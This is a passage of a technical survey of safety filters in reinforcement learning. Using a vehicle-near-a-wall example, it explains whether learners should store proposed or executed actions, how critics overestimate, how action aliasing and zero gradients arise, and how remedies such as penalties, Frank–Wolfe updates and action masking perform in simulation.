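A penalty does not change this reasoning. Markgraf and colleagues show that the critic's value then equals the task value minus the expected discounted sum of penalties. If the penalty is the squared correction, each proposal of −1.5 incurs a penalty of $1.3^2=1.69$, and the policy's value falls from 2 to $2-16.9=-14.9$. A policy that proposes −0.2 directly moves the vehicle in the same way, incurs no penalty and keeps its value of 2. The penalty therefore changes the value of particular policies without lowering the best achievable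 return, because the policy can propose any allowed action directly. A policy with exploration noise will still incur some penalty near the boundary, since some of its proposals fall outside the allowed set.

Attaching the penalty to the executed action can make the critic undervalue safe actions. If half the proposals at $q=0.1$ are −0.2 and half are −1.5, all the records contain the executed action −0.2, but half of them carry a penalty of 1.69. The critic learns the average, so it undervalues −0.2 by 0.845 per step, even when the policy proposes that action directly. The size of this error depends on the mix of old policies in the stored data. A learner that stores executed actions can apply the penalty elsewhere. Kushwaha and Biron add it to the actor's loss, and Markgraf and colleagues propose a separate critic that estimates future penalties from the proposed actions.

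Both records can be kept because both are true samples from the same penalised environment. The filter passes −0.2 unchanged, so the record of the executed action correctly shows what would have happened if the policy had proposed −0.2. An off-policy learner can use the two records together, but an on-policy learner can't, because its policy didn't choose the executed action.

### How a critic trained on executed actions can overestimate

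The argument for storing the executed action is that it caused the outcome. As Krasowski and colleagues put it, the learner is then correctly rewarded for the transition that took place. The record is accurate for both the original and the filtered environment, because safe actions have the same effects in both. The two environments differ only in the effects of unsafe actions, and records of only executed actions contain no information about those effects.

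The gap matters because the critic's target includes the value of the policy's next action. If the policy proposes −1.5 and the learner uses that action unfiltered in the target, the critic must estimate the value of an action absent from its training data.

Suppose exploration has produced executed velocities of −0.2 and above, such as 0 and 0.5, and each unit of velocity toward the wall adds 1 to the reward in these records. The critic is a straight line, $Q(v)=k-v$, and starts at the correct value, $k=1.8$. It correctly gives $Q(-0.2)=2$. But the line also extends to the proposed velocity, where it gives $Q(-1.5)=3.3$, although proposing −1.5 is worth only 2.

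The target for the executed action −0.2 is now $0.2+0.9\times3.3=3.17$. The targets for all the other recorded actions rise by the same 1.17, so the whole line moves up and the next extrapolation is higher still:

| Update | Extrapolated value at −1.5 | New value at −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.30 | 3.17 |
| 2 | 4.47 | 4.22 |
| 3 | 5.52 | 5.17 |
| Limit | 15.00 | 13.70 |

The values stop rising when $k=0.9(k+1.5)$, which gives $k=13.5$. The critic's estimate for executing −0.2 is then 13.7, and the true value is 2.

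The limit can be interpreted by imagining a vehicle with no filter and no wall. If it drove at −1.5 forever, it would earn 1.5 per step, for a value of 15. One step at −0.2 followed by that impossible drive is worth $0.2+0.9\times15=13.7$. The critic has therefore estimated the return from switching off the filter after one step, using data in which the filter prevented every crash.

The error in effect rewards the learner for being corrected, the opposite of a correction penalty. Each update adds a bonus to the correct target, equal to the discount factor times the critic's slope times the correction, or $0.9\times1\times1.3=1.17$. Discounted over an infinite future, this bonus adds up to 11.7, which is exactly the overestimate. With a discount factor of 0.99, the overestimate would be about 129, against a true value of 20.

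A deterministic actor makes the overestimate worse, because the slope of $Q$ at −1.5 pushes it to propose more speed toward the wall. If the actor moves to −1.6, the filter still executes −0.2 and the true value is still 2, but the critic's estimate for −0.2 settles at 14.6. Each step deeper into the unsafe region increases the correction and therefore the overestimate. New records don't correct the critic, because the filter also turns every further proposal into −0.2. The actor keeps drifting until it reaches the limits on the policy's output.

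The problem remains when the vehicle can move, because the same critic, $Q(q,v)=13.5-v$, still satisfies its training equation at every distance from the wall. The true value of the policy that always proposes −1.5 is 6.9 at $q=1$ and 0.71 at $q=0.1$, because the filter slows the vehicle as it gets closer. The critic's estimate for that proposal is 15 at both distances, so it doesn't reflect the value of having space in front of the vehicle.

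The harmful case requires a task that rewards approaching the boundary and a critic that continues this trend past it. A neural network may not extrapolate in a straight line. And if the reward were $+v$, so that retreating was rewarded, the critic would underestimate the value of an unsafe proposal and the actor would move back toward the safe set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) makes the general point that a critic can be accurate on safe actions and still have its optimum outside the safe set.

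This failure appears when someone changes the stored action without changing the rest of the algorithm. It doesn't come from naive composition, in which the critic has data about the proposed actions.

### Making the executed action consistent

Both the critic's target and the actor's update must change. For the target, Markgraf and colleagues state explicitly that if the critic evaluates executed actions, the next action must be projected too. With this change, the target in the example becomes $0.2+0.9\,Q(-0.2)$, and the critic settles at the correct value of 2.

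That fixes the critic on safe actions but not the actor. The critic's line still extends to $Q(-1.5)=3.3$, so an actor updated with the slope at its unfiltered proposal still drifts toward higher speeds. Using the slope at −0.2 instead doesn't help, because it is also −1. The update also has to account for how the executed action changes with the proposed one. At −1.5, a slightly different proposal still gives −0.2, so the correct derivative is zero and the actor stays where it is.

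With several action dimensions, part of the derivative survives. Gros and colleagues show that the gradient of a filtered deterministic policy is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a matrix $M$, and that leaving out $M$ generally biases the update. For a single linear barrier constraint with normal vector $c$, differentiating the filter's formula gives

$$M=I-\frac{cc^\top}{\|c\|^2}$$

whenever the correction is nonzero. This matrix removes the part of the gradient that points across the constraint and keeps the part that runs along it. A vehicle in two dimensions could still learn to move sideways along the wall, but would get no signal about how hard to push into it.

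Kushwaha and Biron apply the first change to SAC, which adds a randomness bonus to the usual return. They store both actions, fit the critic to the executed one, and filter the next action before putting it in the target. The randomness bonus uses the probability of the proposed action. This combination is consistent because it gives exactly SAC's target in the filtered environment, with the filter built into the critic. If $Q_{\text{exec}}$ is the value of executing an action, the value of proposing $u$ is $Q_{\text{exec}}(x,\phi(x,u))$. The critic no longer has to learn from data that proposing −1.5 has the same effect as proposing −0.2.

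Filtering the target adds computation because it requires solving one quadratic program per sampled transition, according to *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, a 2026 paper on teams of robots that learn to do without a filter.

At the paper's batch size and update rate, this comes to 8,192 programs per environment step, or about 3 seconds at 0.4 milliseconds each. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* avoids this computation with implicit Q-learning, a method that learns state values from the stored actions alone. Its target uses the value of the next state, so training never evaluates the critic on an action missing from the data.

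SARSA, an older algorithm, avoids the problem in a similar way. Its target uses the action that the machine executed at the next step, which is safe by construction, so it needs no special care, as Gros and colleagues note. Q-learning's target instead uses the next action that the critic rates highest, so the learner must restrict that choice to safe actions.

The same restriction matters when Q-learning chooses what to do. Picking the action with the highest $Q$ and then filtering it can give a worse result than picking the best safe action directly. Suppose an action has two parts and

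$$Q(u_1,u_2)=-(u_1-1)^2-(u_2-u_1)^2,$$

with $u_1\le0$ as the safety constraint. The unrestricted best action is $(1,1)$, which the filter moves to $(0,1)$, with a value of −2. The best safe action is $(0,0)$, with a value of −1. The filter finds the nearest safe action, and nearness says nothing about how the second part should change once the first is limited. Gros and colleagues therefore recommend maximising $Q$ over the safe set instead of projecting afterwards.

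### Why on-policy methods need the proposed action

There is another reason to record the proposed action in on-policy methods with a stochastic actor. The update multiplies the advantage by the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the recorded action, and filtering the action greatly changes that probability.

Suppose the policy at $q=0.1$ draws proposals from a normal distribution with mean −1.5 and standard deviation 0.5. About 99.5% of them are below −0.2, and the filter changes each of these to exactly −0.2. Nearly all the probability of the executed actions is then at a single point, where an ordinary density doesn't exist. In one dimension, one can compute the probability at that point and differentiate it. With several dimensions and constraints, this probability spreads over the boundary of the safe set, and Markgraf and colleagues note that the filtered distribution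 generally has no closed formula.

Inserting the executed action into the formula for the proposal distribution gives the wrong score. For the mean of a normal distribution, the score is the action minus the mean, divided by the variance. With a mean of −1.5 and a variance of 0.25, proposals of −1.8 and −1.2 have scores of −1.2 and +1.2, and over many proposals the scores average to zero. The executed action is −0.2 every time, so its scores average to +5.2 instead of zero.

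Using the executed action makes the update sensitive to errors in the critic. Nearly all proposals in this state have the same outcome, so their true advantages are almost zero. If the critic's estimate of the state's value is too low and every advantage comes out at 0.5, the correct updates still cancel on average. With the executed action, each update pushes the mean by $0.5\times5.2=2.6$ in the same direction. If the critic's estimate is too high, the push reverses and drives the mean further into the unsafe region. In both cases the critic's error moves the policy, even though nothing in the data favours one proposal over another.

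PPO has an additional difficulty because it compares the new and old probabilities of each recorded action and usually stops rewarding changes beyond 20%. Moving the mean from −1.5 to −1.45 changes the density at −1.5 by half a percent, but raises the density at −0.2, far out in the tail, by 29%. If −0.2 is the recorded action, this tiny change to the policy would exceed the limit.

Gros and colleagues prove that the right combination is simple:

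$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(u_{\text{prop}}\mid x)\,A(x,u_{\text{exec}})\big].$$

Here $J$ is the expected return with the filter on, $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, and $A$ is the advantage under the filtered policy. The estimate uses the log-probability of the proposed action and the advantage of the executed action. It is unbiased, so it equals the true gradient on average, if the advantages are accurate and the data come from the current policy running with its filter.

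The proof replaces the filter with a smooth approximation that never maps two different proposals to the same action. The executed action then has a density, equal to the density of its proposal times a factor for how much the approximation compresses nearby proposals. That factor depends on the filter, not on the policy's parameters, so it drops out of the gradient of the log-probability. The result follows in the limit as the approximation approaches the real filter. The proof requires that the constraints meet some regularity conditions and that the filter's rules don't depend on the policy's parameters.

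The same formula can be derived more directly by treating the filter as part of the environment. The proposal is then the action, so the standard policy gradient uses the proposal's log-probability and the advantage of proposing it. Because the filter changes −1.5 to −0.2, proposing −1.5 has the same consequences as executing −0.2, and the two advantages are equal.

Gros and colleagues say that the performance a learner loses by ignoring the filter probably depends on the problem, but they don't measure it. In simulation, they apply the correct formula to a small system that must stay inside a disc, but don't compare it with an incorrect version.

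### When the two views give identical updates

For one family of algorithms, the choice between putting the filter in the environment and putting it in the policy makes no difference at all. Markgraf and colleagues prove this for stochastic actors with a state-value critic $V(x)$ and generalised advantage estimation, a standard way of computing advantages from a sequence of prediction errors:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(x_{t+1})-V(x_t).$$

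The constant $\lambda$ controls how quickly the weight of later errors falls. No action appears in these formulas. When the moving vehicle goes from 0.1 to 0.08 and earns 0.2, the prediction error is the same whether the engineer records the action as −1.5 or −0.2. The critic's update is also the same, because it depends only on states and rewards. An action enters only through the log-probability, where the result of Gros and colleagues requires the proposed action in both views.

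If the two learners start with the same parameters and settings, their first updates are therefore identical. They then have the same policy and collect data from the same distribution, so by induction they make the same update from any given data at every later step. This result is much stronger than the theorem that both views have the same optimum, because it covers all of training, including runs that end in a poor policy.

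The lemma applies to advantage actor-critic (A2C), a basic on-policy algorithm. Markgraf and colleagues do not analyze PPO or SAC. The argument seems to apply to PPO with a state-value critic, because the only actions in its update are the proposals in the probability ratio. It does not apply to SAC or to algorithms with deterministic actors, because their critics take an action as input.

### Which action to store

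Whether to train on the executed action or the proposed one depends on the algorithm, so the advice in the literature can look contradictory. Bista's textbook recommends training the critic on the executed action. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) states that on-policy algorithms must store the proposed action.

The textbook's advice suits an off-policy learner with a critic $Q(x,u)$, as long as the learner also filters the next action in the target and accounts for the filter in the actor's update. If an engineer then retunes the filter, the learner can keep its old data and compute new targets with the new filter, because executing −0.2 still takes the vehicle from 0.1 to 0.08. A record that paired the proposed action with that result would no longer hold.

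The advice about the critic does not apply to PPO or A2C, because their critic, $V(x)$, has no action input. However, a coding error can still bias the actor's update. If the programmer overwrites the record's single action field with the executed action, the actor's log-probability will be computed for that action instead of the proposed one. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues avoid this by storing the proposed action with the reward and next state that the executed action produced.

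For off-policy algorithms, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues allow storing either the proposed action or the filtered one, and suggest treating the filter as an expert whose actions the learner can study. An off-policy learner can use an expert's data. But if the filter will also override the policy at every future step, the critic's target has to include those overrides, or the critic will estimate the return of the policy without the filter. Storing the proposed action is the better choice for an engineer who doesn't want to modify the target and the actor, because it is correct without those changes as long as the filter stays fixed.

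## Theory of the learning signal lost when many unsafe actions become one

An algorithm that stores the right action and computes the right target can still learn slowly near unsafe states, because the filter discards information. At $q=0.1$ with $\alpha=2$, proposals of −0.3 and −1.5 both lead to an executed velocity of −0.2. Their outcomes are identical, so nothing in the data favors the nearly safe proposal. Markgraf and colleagues call this mapping of many unsafe proposals to one executed action "action aliasing".

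### Which proposals the filter merges

In one dimension, the filter merges all proposals below the limit. In several dimensions, the result depends on the shape of the safe set. Suppose the safe actions in state $x$ form a convex set $S$, and let $u_b$ be a point on its boundary. The outward normals at $u_b$ are the vectors that make an angle of at least 90 degrees with every direction from $u_b$ into the set:

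$$N(u_b)=\{\,n:\ n^\top(u-u_b)\le 0\ \text{ for all } u\in S\,\}.$$

A filter that executes the nearest safe action maps every proposal of the form $u_b+\zeta n$, with $\zeta>0$, to $u_b$. The squared distance from such a proposal to any other safe action $u$ is

$$\|u_b+\zeta n-u\|^2=\zeta^2\|n\|^2+\|u_b-u\|^2+2\zeta\,n^\top(u_b-u).$$

The first term is the squared distance to $u_b$. The second is positive and the third is at least zero, so $u_b$ is always nearer.

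Where the boundary is smooth, it has only one outward direction, so the filter merges proposals along a line. For example, when a vehicle moves in a plane beside a single wall, the filter might limit its velocity toward the wall to −0.2 and leave its velocity along the wall unchanged. The proposals (−1.5, 0.4) and (−0.5, 0.4) then both become (−0.2, 0.4), while (−1.5, 0.9) becomes (−0.2, 0.9).

The filter removes more of the learning signal in corners. If the vehicle is 0.1 from each of two perpendicular walls, neither velocity component may be below −0.2. The filter changes every proposal that breaks both limits to (−0.2, −0.2), so a whole region of proposals has the same outcome.

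### How the critic becomes flat

Markgraf and colleagues prove that, in the filtered environment, every unsafe proposal $u_e$ that the filter maps to $u_b$ has the same value and the same advantage as $u_b$:

$$Q(x,u_e)=Q(x,u_b),\qquad A(x,u_e)=A(x,u_b).$$

The proof uses only the definition of $Q$ as the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Both proposed actions lead to the same executed action, so the reward and the next state have the same distributions. The critic's value therefore doesn't change along the outward normal.

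Suppose the reward in the wall example is instead $-(v-0.3)^2$, where $v$ is the executed velocity. The best velocity is then 0.3, a slow retreat well inside the safe range. If, as before, the vehicle returns to $q=0.1$ after every step, the action affects only the immediate reward, so the slope of $Q$ equals the slope of the reward.

| Proposed velocity | Executed velocity | Reward with the filter | Slope with the filter | Slope without the filter |
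|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −0.2 | −0.25 | 0 | 3.6 |
| −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.25 | 0 | 2.2 |
| −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.25 | 0 | 1.2 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.16 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the filter, a deterministic actor that proposes −1.5 would get a strong gradient toward 0.3, but with the filter and an exact critic it gets no gradient. It keeps proposing −1.5, which the filter changes to −0.2, and loses 0.25 per step, although the safe velocity 0.3 would lose nothing. More data won't fix this, because the critic's gradient at −1.5 gets closer to zero as the critic becomes more accurate.

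A stochastic actor does only slightly better. When its proposals have mean −1.5 and standard deviation 0.5, as in the previous section, so few are safe that the average gradient with respect to the mean is about 0.003, less than a thousandth of the 3.6 it would be without the filter.

The flat region does little harm if the best safe action is on the boundary. With the earlier reward of $-v$, the best safe velocity at $q=0.1$ is −0.2, so every proposal below that is already optimal as long as the filter stays on. In two tasks, Markgraf and colleagues train a critic for a single state and then move one action along the critic's slope for 50 steps. In a quadrotor balancing task, where the best action is inside the safe set, the action stays outside the set, and projecting it doesn't give the best safe action. In a navigation task, where the best safe action is on the boundary, the action also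 stays outside, but it lies on the outward normal through the best safe action, so the filter would project it onto that best action.

### The zero-gradient problem

When the filter is the last layer of the policy, the critic evaluates only executed actions, so it has no flat region to learn. The loss appears instead in the actor's update. For a deterministic actor $\pi_\theta$, the chain rule gives three factors:

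$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(x)\;\nabla_u\phi(x,u)\;\nabla_{u_{\text{exec}}}Q(x,u_{\text{exec}})\big].$$

In the example, the critic's slope at the executed velocity of −0.2 is 1.0, which correctly indicates that a faster retreat is better. But the middle factor, the filter's derivative, is zero at −1.5, so the product is also zero.

When a safety filter maps many unsafe actions to one safe action, the policy can lose its learning signal. Lin, Hung and colleagues describe this zero-gradient problem for reinforcement learning with action constraints in *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021). They compare it to a rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for every negative input and passes back no gradient there. They expect the problem to be worst early in training, when an untrained network is likely to propose actions far outside the safe set.

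With several action dimensions, the middle factor is a matrix. When one barrier constraint is active, it is the matrix $M$ from the previous section, whose rank (the number of independent directions it preserves) is one less than the number of action dimensions. Each further independent constraint removes another direction, so a two-dimensional action in the corner between two walls has none left. In the navigation illustration by Markgraf and colleagues, an action that follows this gradient gets stuck on a corner of the safe set.

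This update requires a differentiable filter. *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) writes the quadratic program as a layer of the network. The layer solves the program with ten rounds of linear equations, each of which a deep learning library can differentiate. Other implementations solve the program first and then differentiate the equations that its solution satisfies. Markgraf and colleagues found that training with this second kind of layer took 3 to 12 times as long as training with an algorithm that leaves the filter in the environment. The slowdown was smallest for the simplest safety constraint. For a single barrier constraint without action limits, the formula for $M$ avoids most of the extra computation.

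Lin and colleagues measured this loss of signal in a simulated bike-sharing system, where an action allocates bikes to stations of limited capacity. They trained a deterministic actor with OptLayer as its last layer and recorded the gradient on each side of the layer. The gradient with respect to the executed action was never zero, but the gradient with respect to the proposed action was close to zero for most of training, and the learner made almost no progress. Actors with an ordinary projection also learned slowly, but their critics were trained on feasible actions and then used to compute slopes at infeasible ones. This is the extrapolation error that can follow from storing executed actions, so the slow learning of these actors isn't evidence of a flat critic.

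### Why an imperfect critic can help

Markgraf and colleagues point out that the zero-gradient problem is always present for a deterministic actor with the filter in the policy, whereas the severity of the flat-critic problem depends on how well the critic has learned. The filter's derivative comes from a formula and is exactly zero along the outward normal, regardless of the critic's estimates or the amount of data. But a network has to learn the critic's flat region from samples, and networks tend to smooth out kinks.

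Suppose a critic's value for each proposal is an average of the true values nearby, weighted by a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. At a proposal of −0.5, the critic's values then rise toward the safe set with a slope of about 0.11 instead of zero. At −1.5, the slope is only 0.003. This averaging therefore helps an actor near the boundary much more than one far outside. Other errors can make the critic's values rise away from the safe set, so an inaccurate critic isn't a reliable way to restore the learning signal.

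A stochastic actor does not need the filter's derivative, because the gradient formula of Gros and colleagues uses the log-probability of the proposed action. However, it still has to learn from proposals that have equal advantages because the filter maps them to the same safe action.

### Penalising the correction

The most common remedy is to subtract a correction penalty from the reward. Markgraf and colleagues use the squared correction with a weight $w$:

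$$r_{\text{pen}}=r-w\,\|u-\phi(x,u)\|^2 .$$

For an unsafe proposal, the gradient of the penalty term is

$$-\nabla_u\,w\,\|u-\phi(x,u)\|^2=2w\,\big(\phi(x,u)-u\big),$$

which is $2w$ times the correction. It points straight back along the outward normal, the direction in which the task reward is flat. In the example, the correction at −1.5 is 1.3, so at weight 1 the actor gets a slope of 2.6 toward the safe set.

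The slope shrinks as the correction does, from 1.2 at a proposal of −0.8 to 0.2 at −0.3 and zero at the boundary. If the actor moves by 0.1 times the slope at each update, it closes a fifth of the remaining gap each time. It gets within 0.01 of the boundary after 22 updates. With an exact critic it never crosses, so it never reaches the slope of 1.0 just inside the safe set, which would take it on to 0.3. Near the boundary the penalty is almost zero, but the actor still loses 0.25 per step.

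In practice, the actor can still cross the boundary in several ways. A larger update can overshoot it, and a smooth critic can blend the zero slope outside with the positive slope inside. Noise also helps. If a stochastic actor's mean is at −0.2, half its proposals are safe, and the actor can learn from them that a faster retreat is better. The engineer can also penalise the size of the correction without squaring it, as Lin and colleagues did in one of their comparison methods. That penalty has a slope of $w$ all the way to the boundary, so even small updates eventually overshoot it.

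A penalty makes the learner maximise something other than the task reward, which can shift the best policy when exploration noise makes some penalties unavoidable. If the actor's standard deviation is fixed at 0.5 in the example, the mean that maximises its expected reward without a penalty is about 0.04. This is closer to the wall than 0.3 because the filter removes the worst outcomes on that side. With a penalty weight of 1, the best mean is about 0.19, and with a weight of 10 it is about 0.45. The larger weight makes the vehicle retreat faster than the task requires, only because this reduces corrections. Markgraf and colleagues found that penalties raised returns in some simulated tasks and lowered them in others.

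### Distance losses and penalty critics

A reward penalty can't repair the zero-gradient problem, because the filter's derivative multiplies the critic's slope whatever reward the critic has learned. With the filter in the policy, the actor needs a second source of gradient that doesn't pass through the filter. One option is a per-sample distance loss, which the engineer adds to the actor's own loss:

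$$L_{\text{dist}}(\theta)=w\,\|\pi_\theta(x)-\phi(x,\pi_\theta(x))\|^2 .$$

The slope of this loss in the example is again 2.6 at weight 1. The slope depends only on the two actions, so it is correct from the first update, before any critic has learned about penalties. The loss also does not change the critic's estimate of the task reward. For a stochastic policy, the same loss can be applied to the mean of the distribution.

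However, the distance loss counts only the current correction, so it is zero for a safe action even if that action takes the vehicle to a place where the filter will have to intervene many times. Markgraf and colleagues also note that this loss can push an action to the boundary of the safe set but no further. That is enough when the best safe action is on the boundary, but it is a drawback when the best one is in the interior.

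They propose a separate penalty critic instead. It estimates the discounted sum of all future penalties from the proposed action:

$$Q_{\text{pen}}(x,u)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k h_{t+k}\,\Big|\,x_t=x,\ u_t=u\Big],\qquad h=w\,\|u-\phi(x,u)\|^2 .$$

Its training target is the current penalty plus $\gamma Q_{\text{pen}}(x',u')$, where $u'$ is the next proposed action, without filtering. The actor then follows the gradient

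$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta\,\nabla_u\phi\,\nabla_{u_{\text{exec}}}Q\;-\;\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta\,\nabla_u Q_{\text{pen}}\big].$$

The first term is the task gradient through the filter. The second bypasses the filter, which restores a gradient in the directions missing from the first. Unlike an actor trained with the distance loss, this actor optimizes the same combination of task reward and long-term penalty as one trained in the filtered environment with a reward penalty.

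The two remedies differ inside the safe set. Suppose the vehicle moves normally and will propose a velocity of −1.5 at the next step. Executing −0.2 now would put it at 0.08, where the next penalty would be 1.80, while executing 0.3 would put it at 0.13, where the next penalty would be 1.54. An accurate penalty critic therefore predicts a lower penalty for retreating at 0.3, whereas the distance loss is zero for both velocities.

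Outside the safe set, an exact penalty critic and a distance loss give the same slope along the outward normal, because unsafe actions that the filter maps to the same safe action have the same future and differ only in their current penalty. The exact critic would therefore also leave the actor at the boundary. In the illustration by Markgraf and colleagues, however, the action with a penalty critic reached the interior, while the one with a distance loss stopped at the boundary. The first action probably crossed the boundary because the learned critic was smooth or the updates were large.

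This remedy requires training another network and choosing a weight, in addition to differentiating the filter. For algorithms such as A2C, whose critic estimates $V(x)$, it has no benefit over a reward penalty because the two methods become the same.

### Updating on both actions

Pham and colleagues keep a stochastic policy and make two updates from each batch of data. They train with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an on-policy algorithm that, like PPO, limits how far each update can change the policy. Their layer also computes a violation cost $c$, the amount by which the proposed action breaks the constraints. For a single constraint in normalised form, $c$ equals the size of the correction, which is 1.3 in the example.

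The first update pairs the proposed actions with the reduced reward $r-c$. Among unsafe proposals, those closer to the limit now receive a higher reward, so the actor can again learn which way to adjust its actions. The slope is about 1 for most proposals and doesn't shrink near the limit. The second update pairs the executed actions with the original reward $r$. If the critic's baseline reflects the reduced rewards, the executed action does better than expected, and the update moves the policy toward it.

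The second update has the same bias as the on-policy methods in the previous section that record the executed action. In simulations of a six-joint robot arm reaching past an obstacle, a policy trained on executed actions alone never learned to reach the target. Pham and colleagues believe that the executed actions were at first too far from the proposals to represent the policy. Their two-step procedure may work because the first update brings the proposals closer to the safe set.

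In the same simulations, the two-step method took 3,250 episodes to reach an average reward of 700, compared with 4,950 for training on unpenalised proposals with the filter on and 5,350 for training without the filter. The filter added about 4 milliseconds to a 60-millisecond step. Pham and colleagues didn't test penalised proposals without the second update, so their results can't separate the benefit of the penalty from that of learning on executed actions.

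### Frank–Wolfe updates

Lin and colleagues remove the filter's derivative from the actor's update without adding a penalty. Their method adapts the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a way to maximise a function over a convex set by moving toward points of the set. For each state in a batch, it does the following:

1. Project the actor's proposal to get the safe action $u_{\text{exec}}$.
2. Take the critic's slope at $u_{\text{exec}}$ and find the safe action $c$ that lies furthest in that direction.
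3. Set a reference action $\tilde u=u_{\text{exec}}+\eta_{\text{FW}}(c-u_{\text{exec}})$, where $\eta_{\text{FW}}$ is a step size between 0 and 1.
4. Move the actor's proposal toward $\tilde u$ with one gradient step on the squared difference $\|\pi_\theta(x)-\tilde u\|^2$.

In the example, let the actor's output range from −1.5 to 1.5. The proposal of −1.5 projects to −0.2, where the critic's slope is 1.0. The slope is positive, so the furthest safe action in the direction of increasing value is 1.5. With a step size of 0.1, the reference action is $-0.2+0.1\times1.7=-0.03$, which is inside the safe set. The squared difference between the proposal and the reference action then gives the actor a slope of 2.94 toward −0.03. Unlike a squared penalty, this target moves the actor across the boundary even when the critic is exact.

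The reward stays the same, and the method uses the critic's slope only at safe actions, where it has training data. It requires a projection and a second optimisation for every state in the batch. Even at a velocity of 0.29, almost the optimum, a fixed step size of 0.1 gives a reference of 0.41, because the critic's slope determines only the direction of the step. For a version with a finite number of states and a separate action for each, Lin and colleagues choose a step size that shrinks as the possible improvement shrinks. They prove that the policy then never gets worse and approaches a point where no small safe change improves it. The proof assumes smooth rewards and dynamics and accurate values, and it doesn't extend to neural networks.

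The neural-network version of the method was tested on a simulated running robot with a limit on its total joint power. The actor's proposals broke the limit in 3% of steps, compared with more than 75% for PPO, TRPO and SAC with a projection. The method also had the highest average return, 6,513, with SAC next at 4,874. Each result is an average over five random seeds. The power limit doesn't come from a barrier function, so the test supports the remedy for aliasing but provides little evidence about the abrupt changes near a barrier.

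### Masking the action range

Aliasing comes from projection, so another solution is to use a different mapping. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, develop continuous action masking, which fits the policy's whole output range into the safe set. Their ray mask moves each proposal along the line between it and the centre $c$ of the safe set:

$$u_{\text{exec}}=c+\frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}(u)}{\lambda_{\text{all}}(u)}\,(u-c).$$

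Here $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ is the distance from the centre to the edge of the safe set in the direction of the proposal, and $\lambda_{\text{all}}$ is the distance to the edge of the full action range in the same direction. No two proposals lead to the same executed action.

At $q=0.1$, the safe velocities run from −0.2 to 1.5, and their centre is 0.65. Proposals below the centre have a full range of 2.15 and a safe range of 0.85, so the mask multiplies their distance from the centre by about 0.40. It still maps a proposal of −1.5 to −0.2, but it now maps −0.8 to 0.08. An actor proposing −1.5 therefore gets a slope of 0.40 toward higher velocities, and it keeps getting a signal until the executed velocity reaches 0.3. If the safe set is very small, the mask compresses the range further, so the slope shrinks but doesn't vanish.

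The ray mask also leaves the policy gradient in its usual form. Stolz and colleagues derive the same gradient formula for the ray mask that Gros and colleagues proved for projection, so PPO's actor update doesn't need to change.

However, the mask also changes safe actions. It turns a safe proposal of −0.2 into 0.31, so it no longer makes the smallest possible correction. The policy can still execute every safe action, so masking doesn't lower the best achievable return. But the policy will almost certainly depend on the filter. To execute 0.3, it has to propose about −0.24, which would drive the vehicle toward the wall without the mask. The method also requires a convex safe set whose centre and edges can be computed in every state. Barrier constraints that are linear in the action, together with fixed actuator limits, give such a set as long as some action remains allowed.

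Stolz and colleagues test two other masks. The generator mask describes the safe set as a centre plus a matrix times a cube, and the policy chooses a point in the cube. Several points may give the same action, but if the matrix has full rank, every action direction keeps a gradient. The distributional mask sets the policy's probability to zero outside the safe set and rescales the rest. Its exact gradient includes a correction for the rescaling, which they leave out because it is too hard to compute. With a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the omission changes the average score from zero to about 5.8, nearly the same bias as inserting the executed action into the ordinary formula. In a six-dimensional walking task, PPO with the distributional mask took about 170 times as long to run as unmasked PPO, compared with 2.7 times for the ray mask and 1.6 times for the generator mask.

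The experiments cover only PPO and compare masking with replacing each unsafe action with a random safe one. Random replacement gives all unsafe proposals in a state the same expected outcome, so the critic is also flat across those proposals. The ray and generator masks had much higher returns in the walking task and in a navigation task, but random replacement did about as well in two quadrotor tasks. Aliasing therefore doesn't always reduce returns much, even when it affects every unsafe proposal. None of the experiments compares masking with projection to the nearest safe action, which is what a barrier filter does.

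## Simulation tests of where the filter is placed and what the learner is told

A benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues compares masking, projection and random replacement, and also varies which record of a filtered step the learner receives. Markgraf and colleagues and Oh and colleagues each published a later study. None of the three studies tests a CBF filter, so their results apply to CBF filters only to the extent that those behave like the filters tested.

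### Replacing, projecting or masking unsafe actions

Krasowski and colleagues used two tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and holding a quadrotor steady in a vertical plane while random disturbances push it. For each task they computed a robust control invariant set, which is a set of states where some action can always keep the system inside the set, whatever the disturbance. They counted such actions as safe. If the policy chooses an unsafe action, replacement executes a random safe action instead, and projection executes the nearest safe one. Masking rescales the policy's whole output range to fit within the safe range.

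They trained five algorithms with ten random seeds each. Three were off-policy: SAC; the deep Q-network (DQN), which chooses among discrete actions; and twin-delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), which has a deterministic actor and two critics. The other two were versions of PPO, one for continuous actions and one for discrete actions.

None of the filtered learners violated the safety constraints, while the unfiltered ones still did after converging. On the quadrotor, when the proposed action was recorded and no penalty was applied, random replacement had the highest average return across the five algorithms and intervened much less often than projection.

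The wall example suggests why a random safe action works better than the nearest one. Suppose again that the reward is $-v$ and the vehicle is at $q=0.1$ with $\alpha=2$. With projection, a proposal of −1.5 earns 0.2, the most that any safe action can earn in that step. Random replacement picks from all the safe velocities, −0.2 to 1.5, so it executes 0.65 and earns −0.65 on average. A policy that proposes −0.2 itself therefore earns 0.85 more per step, on average, than one that relies on the filter.

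Random replacement therefore has a built-in penalty for corrections, although the penalty doesn't grow with the size of the correction. Krasowski and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the lower intervention rate they found.

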